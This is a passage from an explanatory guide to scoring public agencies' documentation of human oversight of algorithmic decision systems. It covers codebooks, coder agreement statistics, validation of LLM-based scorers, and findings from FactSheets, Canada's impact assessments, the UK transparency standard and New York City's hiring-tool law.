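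The list of search terms should be broad. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings in AI model documentation. A coder who searches the benefits agency's manual for "override" could easily miss a section called "Departing from the recommendation".

The cut-off date determines which version of a document counts. Coders should save a copy of every document, because web pages change. The UK guidance, for example, is dated January 2023 but describes an announcement made in February 2024, so the date does not show which version a coder read. For logs, the cut-off becomes a period, such as January to June. If an agency sends an improved procedure after the cut-off, the regulator can mention it but should score the old one, because otherwise the agencies scored last would have the most time to improve.

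### Writing the codebook

A codebook is the set of written instructions for turning documents into scores. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, show one way to choose the items to score. They drew criteria from a literature review, revised them with a group of experts, and arranged the resulting 56 in a grid, with data, model, code and system as the rows and development, assessment, mitigation and assurance as the columns. An empty cell in such a grid may mean a criterion is missing. For each item, coders need a definition, a list of documents to check, a description of each score level (an anchor), an example at each level, and rules for borderline cases.

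Yes/no items are quick to score and leave less room for disagreement, but a single vague sentence and a ten-page procedure get the same score. Mamirov and colleagues used three levels: "detailed", "mentioned" and "absent". More levels preserve more information, but coders can disagree about each extra boundary. Three or four levels are probably enough for most documents.

Counting keywords would be easier still, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) points out that such rules typically fail to measure the intended concept. For example, the benefits agency's manual could contain the word "override" thirty times and still forbid overrides.

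The regulator must also choose what the levels measure. A presence score records whether a document mentions something. A specificity score records whether it says who does what, when and to which cases. An evidence score records whether anything shows that people do it. Consider this passage from an invented oversight procedure:

> 4.2 A trained caseworker reviews every flag before the agency refuses a claim. Caseworkers may reject any flag they believe is wrong. Team leaders regularly monitor the quality of reviews.

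The evidence scores below use the 0-to-3 scale from the override example, where a workable design with no sign of use gets a 1.

| Item | Presence (0–1) | Evidence (0–3) | Reason for the evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each flag | 1 | 1 | The rule is clear, but there is no record of anyone following it |
| The reviewer can reject a flag | 1 | 1 | There is no example of a rejected flag or a cancelled refusal |
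| Someone checks the reviews | 1 | 0 | "Regularly" leaves out how often, what they check and what happens next |
| Total | 3 out of 3 | 2 out of 9 | |

The same three sentences score full marks for presence but less than a quarter for evidence. Their specificity score would fall in between, since only the first two are fairly precise.

Suppose the agency also sends a team leader's report for March. It lists the case numbers of 60 flags that she rechecked, the five that caseworkers had wrongly confirmed, and the corrected payments. If the codebook accepts a dated record of use in place of a walk-through, the score for the third item rises to 2. It would rise to 3 if a sample of such reports covered the whole period. The coders would still be relying on the team leader's account, so the regulator should request some of the 60 files.

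Scoring presence is reasonable when the law only requires a document to exist, or when researchers are quickly surveying several hundred organisations to decide where to look more closely. Specificity suits decision letters, because the cleaner needs to know the £2,000 figure and the two dates. Claims about human review need an evidence score, because agencies can write them with so little effort.

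### Missing and not-applicable items

An empty cell in the score sheet can have several causes, and the codebook needs a separate code for each:

- **absent:** the coders have the right document and it does not cover the item
- **not asked:** the agency filled in a template that has no field for the item
- **withheld:** the agency refused to supply the information or blacked it out
- **not found:** the coders followed the search rule to the end without success
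- **not applicable:** the item could not apply to this system

Das and Guha call the second case structural omission and distinguish it from reporting omission, where the field exists but nobody filled it in. If a register has no field for appeals, its designers are at fault, and marking down the agency would be unfair. Das and Guha also declined to fill gaps with estimates, which is sensible because an agency that leaves out its override rate may not resemble one that publishes it.

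A stated reason for missing information helps coders choose the right code. The UK guidance recommends publishing a partly redacted record, with a brief explanation of the redactions, over publishing nothing, and it requires a short explanation if no appeals process is necessary. Peljto and colleagues cite a survey of 34 European registers that similarly recommends that organisations justify missing information instead of leaving fields empty. Coders should still check the reason. For example, "not applicable" cannot be right for appeals if the agency refuses people money.

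These codes can change a score considerably. Suppose an agency meets 10 of 20 items, and of the rest, 4 are absent, 3 withheld and 3 not applicable, which leaves 17 items that apply. If the regulator counts the withheld items as failures, the agency scores 10 out of 17, or 59%. If the regulator leaves them out, the agency scores 10 out of 14, or 71%, and so gains twelve points by refusing to answer. If the agency would have met all three, it would score 13 out of 17, or 76%. The regulator can publish the range from 59% to 76%, or use the lower figure if it warned agencies beforehand that withheld items would count against them.

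### Piloting and independent coding

A pilot tests the codebook before researchers use it for the real scoring. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers code a small random sample by hand, study the disagreements and revise the rules. They tried this with a codebook for identifying references to an adversary's domestic politics. The revised version had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (explained below), rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Part of the gain may have come from the coders having seen the same texts before. But agreement between the humans and most of the newer language models also rose, and familiarity is less likely to explain that increase.

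After the pilot, the regulator freezes the codebook. Two coders then score the documents without seeing each other's work or discussing hard cases. With forty agencies, it is best for both coders to score every document. For larger collections, double-coding a random sample may be enough. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand public policy, two people independently labelled a random 20% of the evaluation set. The sample should be random because coders who choose the documents themselves may choose easy ones. The agreement figures should exclude pilot documents, since the coders have already discussed them.

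### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders judge 100 items as present or absent, with these results:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Coder A: absent | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 items, so raw agreement is 90%. But each coder chose "present" 90% of the time. If they had handed out labels at random at those rates, both would have said "present" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and "absent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which gives a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible above chance:

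κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Raw agreement is high because the coders agree on many easy items. Of the 15 items that at least one coder judged absent, both coders judged only 5 absent. A regulator that plans to write to agencies about missing safeguards cares mainly about these 15. If the coders had agreed on 45 "present" and 45 "absent" items, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

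Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. In the example, Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is about 0.18, so alpha is 0.45, nearly the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with more than two coders and with missing data. On a graded scale, both alpha and a weighted version of kappa can treat a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

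The same effect appears in real data. Nakamura and colleagues had three people code 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. In the study on fiscal policy, pairs of coders agreed on 88% of the texts and alpha was 0.73. In the study on commercial issues, they agreed on 90%, but alpha was only 0.37. Fewer than 14% of the labels in that study were positive, so most of the agreement was that the topic was absent.

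Kappa can be low even when the coders do good work. When nearly every agency has a feature, kappa depends on a handful of cases. If one of the ten disagreements in the example became an agreement on "absent", kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.52. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval around 0.44 of about 0.16 to 0.73, which is too wide to distinguish poor coders from fairly good ones. The regulator should therefore publish the table of counts along with kappa and its interval.

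Verbal labels are popular but not very helpful. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) quotes a scale that labels values from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". A moderate value such as 0.44 may be acceptable for comparing the averages of two large groups of agencies, but it is too low for fining a single agency.

Kappa should also be calculated separately for each item. If every agency names a reviewer and none publishes its logs, the coders will agree perfectly on both items. Pooling these items with the rest will raise the overall kappa, even if the coders cannot agree on which agencies give caseworkers enough time. Decisions about which items are not applicable also need a separate agreement figure, because they change the denominator. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), which had experts rate conversations, included the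 decision whether to give a score at all in its agreement statistics.

### Settling disagreements and reporting

The coders calculate agreement before they discuss their differences, since discussion would make the figure meaningless. They then identify the cause of each disagreement. If one coder overlooked a paragraph, they correct the score. If the codebook was unclear, they revise it and rescore that item for every agency. If the document itself is ambiguous, a third person can decide. A senior expert will usually be the fastest, but should write down the reason so that similar cases are scored the same way.

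Some disagreements come from one coder being stricter throughout. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Hunter and colleagues had six legal experts rate documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act on a scale of 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.651, but would have been 0.786 without two experts whose scores leaned strongly in opposite directions. Marino and colleagues kept both, because dropping people after seeing their scores makes any measure look better than it is. Comparing coders' average scores during the pilot would reveal this problem in time to fix it with training.

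Some documents remain ambiguous however good the codebook is. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing them into a category, for instance by scoring every unclear case as zero, may improve agreement but harm validity. They propose reporting a range instead. If 26 of the 40 agencies clearly let caseworkers reject any flag, 10 clearly do not and 4 are ambiguous, then between 65% and 75% of agencies do.

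The published report should include the codebook, the search rule, the cut-off date, the number of items under each missing-data code, and the agreement figures from before the coders discussed their scores. It should also give every score with the passage that supports it. An agency that disagrees with a score can then point to a different passage, which is much quicker to settle than a dispute about a total.

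### How language models score documents

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can do some of the scoring. In the simplest arrangement, a program gives the model one codebook item, its anchors and the relevant passages, and the model returns a score, a reason and a quotation. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that splits long documents into sections, retrieves the passages relevant to one criterion at a time, links each score to excerpts and logs every run. Human reviewers must finish their own assessment before seeing the model's, so its score cannot influence them. The published demonstration scores only one research paper, so it shows how the tool works but not whether its scores are accurate.

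Mamirov and colleagues automated the search as well. For each topic, their program searched public sources, three LLMs independently labelled the results "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the program kept the majority label. Scoring the documentation of 50 AI models cost less than $3. A majority vote removes occasional slips by one model but not errors that all three share, such as mistaking confident wording for detail.

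AIReg-Bench is the closest test of the regulator's task. It consists of 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, each written to show compliance with one of five articles of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. Three legal experts rated each excerpt, and Marino and colleagues compared their median rating with the ratings of ten LLMs. Agreement with the experts' median, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. o3 mini rated 54.2% of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. Telling another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but worsened its results on the other measures.

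These figures are encouraging, but they may not carry over to the forty agencies. An LLM wrote the excerpts because hardly any real documentation of this kind is public. Each excerpt was short and dealt with one article, whereas an agency's evidence may be scattered across a manual, a contract and several spreadsheets. Newer models may do better, but Marino and colleagues note that developers could write their documents to get high scores from an automated scorer, and the fictional developers had no reason to do this.

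Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 LLMs on their 14 political science tasks. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, average alpha among the humans was 0.61, and alpha between the humans and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, average alpha among the humans was 0.28, and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the humans. This suggests that much of the apparent model error comes from ambiguity in the text or the codebook. However, the human coders had no training or practice round, so a well-prepared team would be harder to match.

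Agreement with people may be the wrong target. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five LLM systems and three trained coders apply a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages from teachers and other educators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human coders' sets of codes overlapped with each other by 0.52 on average and with the LLMs' sets by 0.30. Yet an expert who compared 855 pairs of human and LLM codings, without knowing which was which, preferred the human coding 51.5% of the time and the LLM coding 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For several codes, the expert rejected a reading that the human coders shared. Only one expert judged the pairs, but the results are a good reason to have someone examine disagreements blind before assuming that the model is wrong.

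No single figure describes how well LLMs match experts. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) tried to combine results from essay scoring, one of the most studied applications, but did not calculate an average because studies used different statistics and some reported only their best result. Anyone who wants to use an LLM scorer therefore has to test it on their own documents.

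### Validating an automated scorer

With forty agencies, the regulator should have people score the documents, because properly validating an LLM would use up most of them. An LLM becomes worthwhile for a collection of thousands of records, like Das and Guha's.

The team first settles the prompt and the model version on pilot documents. It then draws a fresh random sample, and two people code it without seeing the model's output. The sample should be random because using the model's own labels to choose documents can inflate agreement. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), which used an LLM to code written responses, kappa between the model and the two human raters was 0.91 and 0.80 on 200 responses, half of them chosen with the help of the model's labels. On the 100 random responses, kappa fell to 0.71 and 0.66, with confidence intervals reaching down to 0.39. The model also agreed more closely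 with the rater who had turned the codebook into its prompt, so at least one coder should have had no part in writing the prompt.

The model's results need to be compared with two things. One is agreement between the two human coders on the same sample, because a model can hardly be expected to match people who don't match each other. The other is a majority-class baseline, a dummy scorer that always gives the most common answer. Suppose the coders settle on labels for 200 records, of which 180 mention human review and 20 do not:

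| Scorer | Correct | Missing reviews detected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "present" | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| LLM | 182 of 200 (91%) | 8 of 20 | 0.42 |

The LLM misses 12 of the 20 records that the regulator wants to find, but a supplier could still truthfully advertise it as 91% accurate. A scorer that doesn't read the records at all would be 90% accurate.

Next, someone should read every disagreement and record its cause. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) did this for questions about privacy policies: one researcher marked whether each LLM answer matched the human answer and coded the reason for each difference, and a second researcher reviewed the codes. Errors in one direction matter most. If the model keeps accepting the word "regularly" as a description of monitoring, the team can add that example to the codebook and test again on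 new records, since retesting on the old ones would mainly show that the model can follow a correction it has just received.

For the full collection, Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several LLMs and having people review the records on which the models disagree. This finds ambiguous cases efficiently but will miss errors that all the models make, so people should also check a random sample of the records on which the models agree. The validation applies only to the model, prompt and type of document that the team tested. If the supplier updates the model during scoring, the team should rescore the hand-coded sample before comparing agencies scored with the old and new versions.

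## What document reviews have found, and what their scores leave out

Researchers and auditors have scored several collections of real documents this way. Authors generally describe what a system is for much better than how well it works or what its human reviewers do. Low scores need careful reading because answers are sometimes missing for innocent reasons. High scores also need it, since people who expect to be scored write with the score in mind.

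### What suppliers tell buyers

In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks AI suppliers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Agencies read the answers when deciding what to buy. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

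For the scoring, they used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. It has three levels, and these are the descriptions for two of its dimensions, slightly shortened:

| Score | Training data | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about how the supplier trained the system or on what data | Nothing, or reassurance without specifics |
| 2 | A general account that lets a buyer draw some inferences | Some information, such as a result without the method |
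| 3 | Specific information about training methods and data | Methods and results, who ran the tests, and when the supplier retests |

CDT did not design its rubric for FactSheets, so the researchers first matched each dimension to the FactSheet questions most likely to produce relevant answers. For the testing dimension, they looked at the answers on performance metrics and independent evaluations. Two researchers scored every FactSheet separately and then resolved their differences.

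Suppliers did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got the top score of 3. On training data, seven got a 3, 10 got a 2 and 22 got the lowest score. Scores for performance metrics were worse still, and no supplier got a 3. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance result, and 18 of these mentioned a metric such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier stated that its chatbot's precision was 79.5% against a target of 90%, but got a 2 because it did not explain how it had measured this.

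These figures probably overstate how much suppliers across the market disclose, since those who avoid disclosure are less likely to join a coalition that asks for it. The researchers also describe their initial agreement as high without giving a kappa or alpha, so it is hard to know how many of the 1s another pair of scorers would have marked as 2s. This uncertainty matters less for the missing performance results, because two scorers are unlikely to disagree about whether an answer contains a number.

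One supplier answered a question about algorithmic bias by saying it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". On the scales from the previous section, this answer gets full marks for presence but 0 for evidence, because the supplier didn't say who reviews what or what they can change. Human review may also be the wrong remedy. Suppose the benefits agency's software wrongly flags 2% of claims from men and 6% of claims from women. A caseworker might correct some of those errors, but he sees one claim at a time, and only someone who compares the two rates would discover the bias.

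The interviews help explain why the answers give so little detail. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry that doubles as a marketplace, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Another answered the question about performance by reporting that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which would interest a buyer but does not show whether the reports are correct. Several suppliers feared that competitors could use public-records requests to obtain anything they wrote. Others had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. Buyers did not always want more detail either. A city finance specialist told the researchers that the programming did not matter, only how the system would solve the problem.

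A score of 1 for testing can therefore mean that the supplier never tested its system, or that it tested the system but did not disclose the results. Kuehnert and colleagues decline to infer intentions from the text, and an agency that scores FactSheets should do the same. If the agency's decision depends on which explanation is right, it will have to ask the supplier.

### A self-assessment that decides how closely others look

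The Canadian government requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire that sorts systems into four impact levels, before launching software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page dated May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Level II starts at 26%, Level III at 51% and Level IV at 76%.

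Suppose the benefits agency were a Canadian department with a risk score of 90 out of 169, or 53%. With 61 mitigation points, or 79%, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. With 62 points, it passes 80%, and its risk score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the rule requiring a human to make the final decision applies only at the two highest levels, so one more mitigation point would free the agency from that rule. The point need not have anything to do with the caseworker, because the tool groups its mitigation questions under consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

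The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because not knowing earns no credit, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. If the agency had never looked into risks worth six of its 90 points, it would score 84, just under 50%, and be rated Level II without earning any deduction. Readers of the published answers would see the same low-risk option whether the agency had checked and found little risk or had not checked at all.

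Peer review should catch some of this. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department must have at least one outside expert review a system at Level II or III and at least two at Level IV. The reviewer starts by comparing the AIA answers with the evidence. If discrepancies call for an updated AIA, the reviewer should wait until the department has dealt with them before continuing. The department then writes a response with corrective actions and commitments, or explains why it rejects a recommendation. It must publish the review before launch, or a plain-language summary if it can justify withholding the full review on grounds of security, privacy or intellectual property. The guide encourages but does not require departments to publish their response.

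This is a much stronger check than FactSheets get, since the coalition's own reviews focus mainly on whether suppliers have answered every question. However, systems at Level I are exempt, so whether a department's answers must be checked depends on the answers themselves. For example, a risk score of 49 is 29% of the maximum and requires a peer review, but the 15% deduction lowers it to just under 25% and removes that requirement. The review also takes place before launch, so it cannot cover what caseworkers do once the system is running.

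The quality of the assessments also depends on who fills them in. The World Privacy Forum's August 2024 report, *AI Governance on the Ground*, cites Treasury Board officials' view that AIAs improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them alongside computer scientists. IT departments often produced the early ones alone. Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed the questionnaire. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so two scores of 45% may be based on different questions.

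### When there is no document

These scores cover only organisations that produced a document. Those that produced none may be breaking the law, may be exempt, or may have no system to document, and a reviewer searching a public website usually cannot tell which.

Canada had this problem from the start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one AIA, from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also reported that the defence department had failed to complete one. Readers could not have discovered this from the government's portal, where a missing assessment looks the same as a system that does not exist.

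By August 2024 the World Privacy Forum had counted 22 published AIAs, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, such as software that sorts visa applications. In November 2025 the government released a register of its AI systems, which Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed in full in *Bureaucratic Silences*. It lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. The ratio of 22 to 409, about 5%, is a poor measure of how many systems have an assessment, because the two counts are more than a year apart and the register includes systems still in development and many that make no decisions about people. Das and colleagues found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, but internal use does not by itself exempt a system, because amendments in 2023 extended the directive to internal services. Someone would have to decide for each entry whether the directive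 applied.

The register is also not an independent check on the AIAs. According to the OECD, the government compiled this early version from existing sources, including the AIAs and access-to-information requests. A system missing from both would be less likely to appear in the register.

The register also helps little with human oversight. Das and colleagues conclude that it obscures the discretion and training that staff need to run these systems. The fields they describe cover subjects such as a system's capabilities, data sources, developer and results, but none covers human review, so much of this information is missing because nobody asked for it. Their analysis is interpretive, and they chose not to calculate agreement between coders, so their findings are better evidence of which subjects the register covers poorly than of how often it does so.

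The UK's template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, does have separate fields for human decisions and review, for the training that users need, and for appeals. But these fields are easy to fill in. The rule from the invented procedure, that a caseworker reviews every flag, would be an acceptable entry even though it shows nothing about the quality of the reviews.

The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In January 2025, the public collection held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The collection has grown since then. The committee's figure suggests slow compliance, but calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many tools were in scope and how many of those were exempt, for example for national security.

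Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit has to report impact ratios. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio or require the audit to check whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes.

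Human involvement mainly affects whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer that believes its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview can decide that the law does not apply and publish nothing, and nobody outside the company can see how much weight the recruiters actually give it.

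Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for the documents of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Fewer than 5% had published an audit if the law covered all 391 employers, but 90% had if it covered only 20, including those 18. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing document does not establish that anyone has broken the law.

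Officials with the power to question companies can assess compliance better, but only if they use that power. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's law on automated hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. They could only call these potential because a company's website doesn't establish whether the law covers its tool. The department relied largely on complaints, but most of the test calls that auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the department.

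A simple remedy would be to require organisations in a regulated sector to publish a short declaration even when they believe they are exempt. An employer would have to state that it uses no covered tool, or that it uses one but gives the score less weight than the interview. Some declarations would be false, but a regulator could pick twenty at random and ask for the hiring records. It would have no sensible basis for doing so if the employers had published nothing.

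### How scoring changes the records

Organisations change their records when they know someone will look, and they may also change the work the records describe. The discussion so far has treated the documents as incomplete but has not considered how scoring them might affect them.

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, use the term in their title for the ways in which keeping records for accountability reshapes an organisation. They build on the work of Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that computers cannot simply record what people do. Somebody first has to reorganise the activity into units that a computer can track. Agre divided the process into five phases, which might look like this if the benefits agency decided to document its caseworkers' reviews:

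1. **Analysis.** A project team breaks a review down into steps, such as opening the flag, checking the income figure and deciding.
2. **Articulation.** The team defines which sequences count as a proper review. A caseworker must select a reason code before he can confirm a flag.
3. **Imposition.** Managers make the new sequence compulsory.
4. **Instrumentation.** The software logs each step, and caseworkers start to work with the log in mind.
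5. **Elaboration.** Managers and auditors analyse the logs, then adjust the codes and targets.

By the fourth phase, a caseworker who is behind on his target has a reason to select "payslip checked" without opening the payslip. A colleague who phones the cleaner's employer may find no code for a phone call, so the log omits it. An auditor who scores the log would rank the first caseworker above the second, even though the second reviewed the case more carefully.

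Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were positive. Some described colleagues who had become more careful and thorough. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. Forty-seven per cent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives employees a motive to control what goes into them.

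The survey shows that evasion happens, but it doesn't reliably measure how common evasion is. The researchers recruited respondents through an online panel, and most had five years' experience or less. Respondents were reporting on colleagues, who may have hidden the worst evasion from them too. The questions also covered record-keeping for any purpose, and only 31% said that their organisation kept records to comply with laws or regulations. Manipulation could be either more or less common in records that an outside regulator will score.

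A cut-off date protects against documents that an agency improves after receiving a request, but not against records that it alters for the audit and later changes back. An assessor can look for such alterations by asking for the change history and comparing the audited month with the months before and after it. If caseworkers select "payslip checked" for 95% of flags in March but 40% in February and April, the March figure should count for little.

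Organisations can also add something for outsiders to see without changing how they work. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this pattern in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. When such structures do little more than show attention, sociologists call this symbolic compliance. It need not involve bad faith, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe that a grievance procedure is what the law requires, especially if every comparable employer has one.

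Edelman and her colleagues later analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had complied with the law, often without examining whether the structures worked. In this way, employers helped to define what compliance meant.

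Checklists for human oversight could go the same way. "Effective" oversight is at least as vague as the ban on discrimination was, so agencies will look at what others do. If most of them appoint an oversight officer, a consultant will probably put "has an oversight officer" on a checklist, and the remaining agencies will appoint one to earn the point. After a few years, average scores will have risen, but the cleaner will be no more likely to get her money. A regulator can test for this by checking the scores' criterion validity, for instance by comparing them with the share of refusals that agencies reverse on appeal (although that share also depends on who appeals).

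*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared the diversity programmes of 708 American workplaces with the make-up of their management over three decades. Diversity training had little effect, while programmes that made particular people responsible for progress were followed by the broadest gains for women and Black employees in management. Both kinds of programme produce documents, so a presence score would treat them as equal. This is a reason for oversight reviews to give more weight to a document that makes a named manager answerable for wrong refusals than to one that lists completed training courses, though whether the same difference holds for algorithmic systems is an open question.

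### Promises that someone can check

Few regulators could afford to test every system directly, even if that might be better than scoring documents. Documents are also useful even when they are poor evidence, because they commit an organisation to a specific claim that an agency can challenge. Now that the supplier has written that it has a mandatory human review process, an agency can ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they see in a day, how many they changed last month and whether anyone compares error rates between groups. Kuehnert and colleagues cite this answer as a useful starting point for a buyer's questions.

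Interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that cities and suppliers do discuss FactSheets. One city's privacy specialist recalled a supplier that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the FactSheet as a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition keep using FactSheets to open discussions with suppliers, but not award a quality certificate based on FactSheets alone. They expect effective governance to also require independent audits, pilots or tests of the system.

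A commitment is useful only if someone could later find that the organisation had broken it. An assessor could hardly show that "We regularly monitor the quality of reviews" was false, but could check "A team leader rechecks 60 flags a month and reports the errors by the tenth of the next month" on the eleventh. The Comptroller's auditors could identify 17 potential problems from outside because Local Law 144 requires employers to publish specific information. Similarly, when a Canadian department publishes its response to a peer review, an assessor can return a year later with the list of corrective actions and ask for proof of each one. An agency that buys software can copy the supplier's most important answers into the contract, so that the supplier faces consequences if they are wrong.

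People write less when their words can be held against them. Suppliers already withhold detail because they expect competitors to read it, and a contractual penalty would give their lawyers another reason to cut. The supplier who answered the privacy specialist candidly might have written nothing useful under threat of a fine. Agencies can partly avoid this by first asking for an exploratory FactSheet, with no penalty for admitting that nobody has tested the system yet. After choosing a supplier, they can negotiate a short list of binding claims, each with a number, a date and a right to inspect the supporting records.

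## Surveying people about explanations

A document review can show that the benefits agency gives reasons in its refusal letters, but not whether the cleaner understood hers. To find that out, a regulator can survey her and other refused claimants, using one of several questionnaires researchers have published or building its own. Most of the published ones measure how well people feel they understand an explanation, which can differ a lot from how well they actually understand it.

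### Building a scale

A scale is a set of questions or statements (items) whose answers add up to one score. Answering several items takes longer than answering one, but a misread question or a wrongly ticked box matters less in a total of eight answers than in a single answer. Most of the scales below use Likert items, which are statements that respondents rate from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5).

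Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) followed most of the standard steps in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, so their work is a useful example. A feature is an input to a prediction, such as income or debt, and their scale measures how well people think they understand one.

Developing a survey scale starts with defining the construct it will measure. Rossberg and colleagues define theirs as how far users perceive that they can comprehend what a feature means and how it may relate to the outcome, so their scale can show only whether users think they understand. A regulator surveying refused claimants might choose "how far claimants feel they know why the agency refused them". That definition leaves out whether claimants agree with the refusal, since someone can understand a decision and still think it is wrong.

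The next step is to write the items. Rossberg and colleagues recommend starting with about three times as many as the final scale needs, including different wordings of the same idea, so that researchers can see from the data which wording works best. Each item should cover only one thing. A claimant who found a letter clear but unfair has no good way to respond to "The letter was clear and fair."

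Experts then judge whether the items cover the construct. In 1975, the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed asking each expert whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call it essential, its content validity ratio (CVR) is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If 18 of 20 experts call an item essential, the ratio is (18 − 10) / 10 = 0.8. It is 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. The ratio an item needs depends on panel size, because a few experts can easily agree by chance. If 20 experts decided by coin toss, 15 or more would choose "essential" only about 2% of the time, so a ratio of 0.5 is fairly convincing. On a panel of five, all the experts would have to agree to give similar confidence.

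Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) calculated the CVR differently in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, counting "useful" ratings together with "essential" ones. Suppose 10 of 20 experts call an item essential, eight useful and two unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio is 0, but counting both groups gives 0.8. Readers who compare CVRs from different papers need to check which ratings each one includes.

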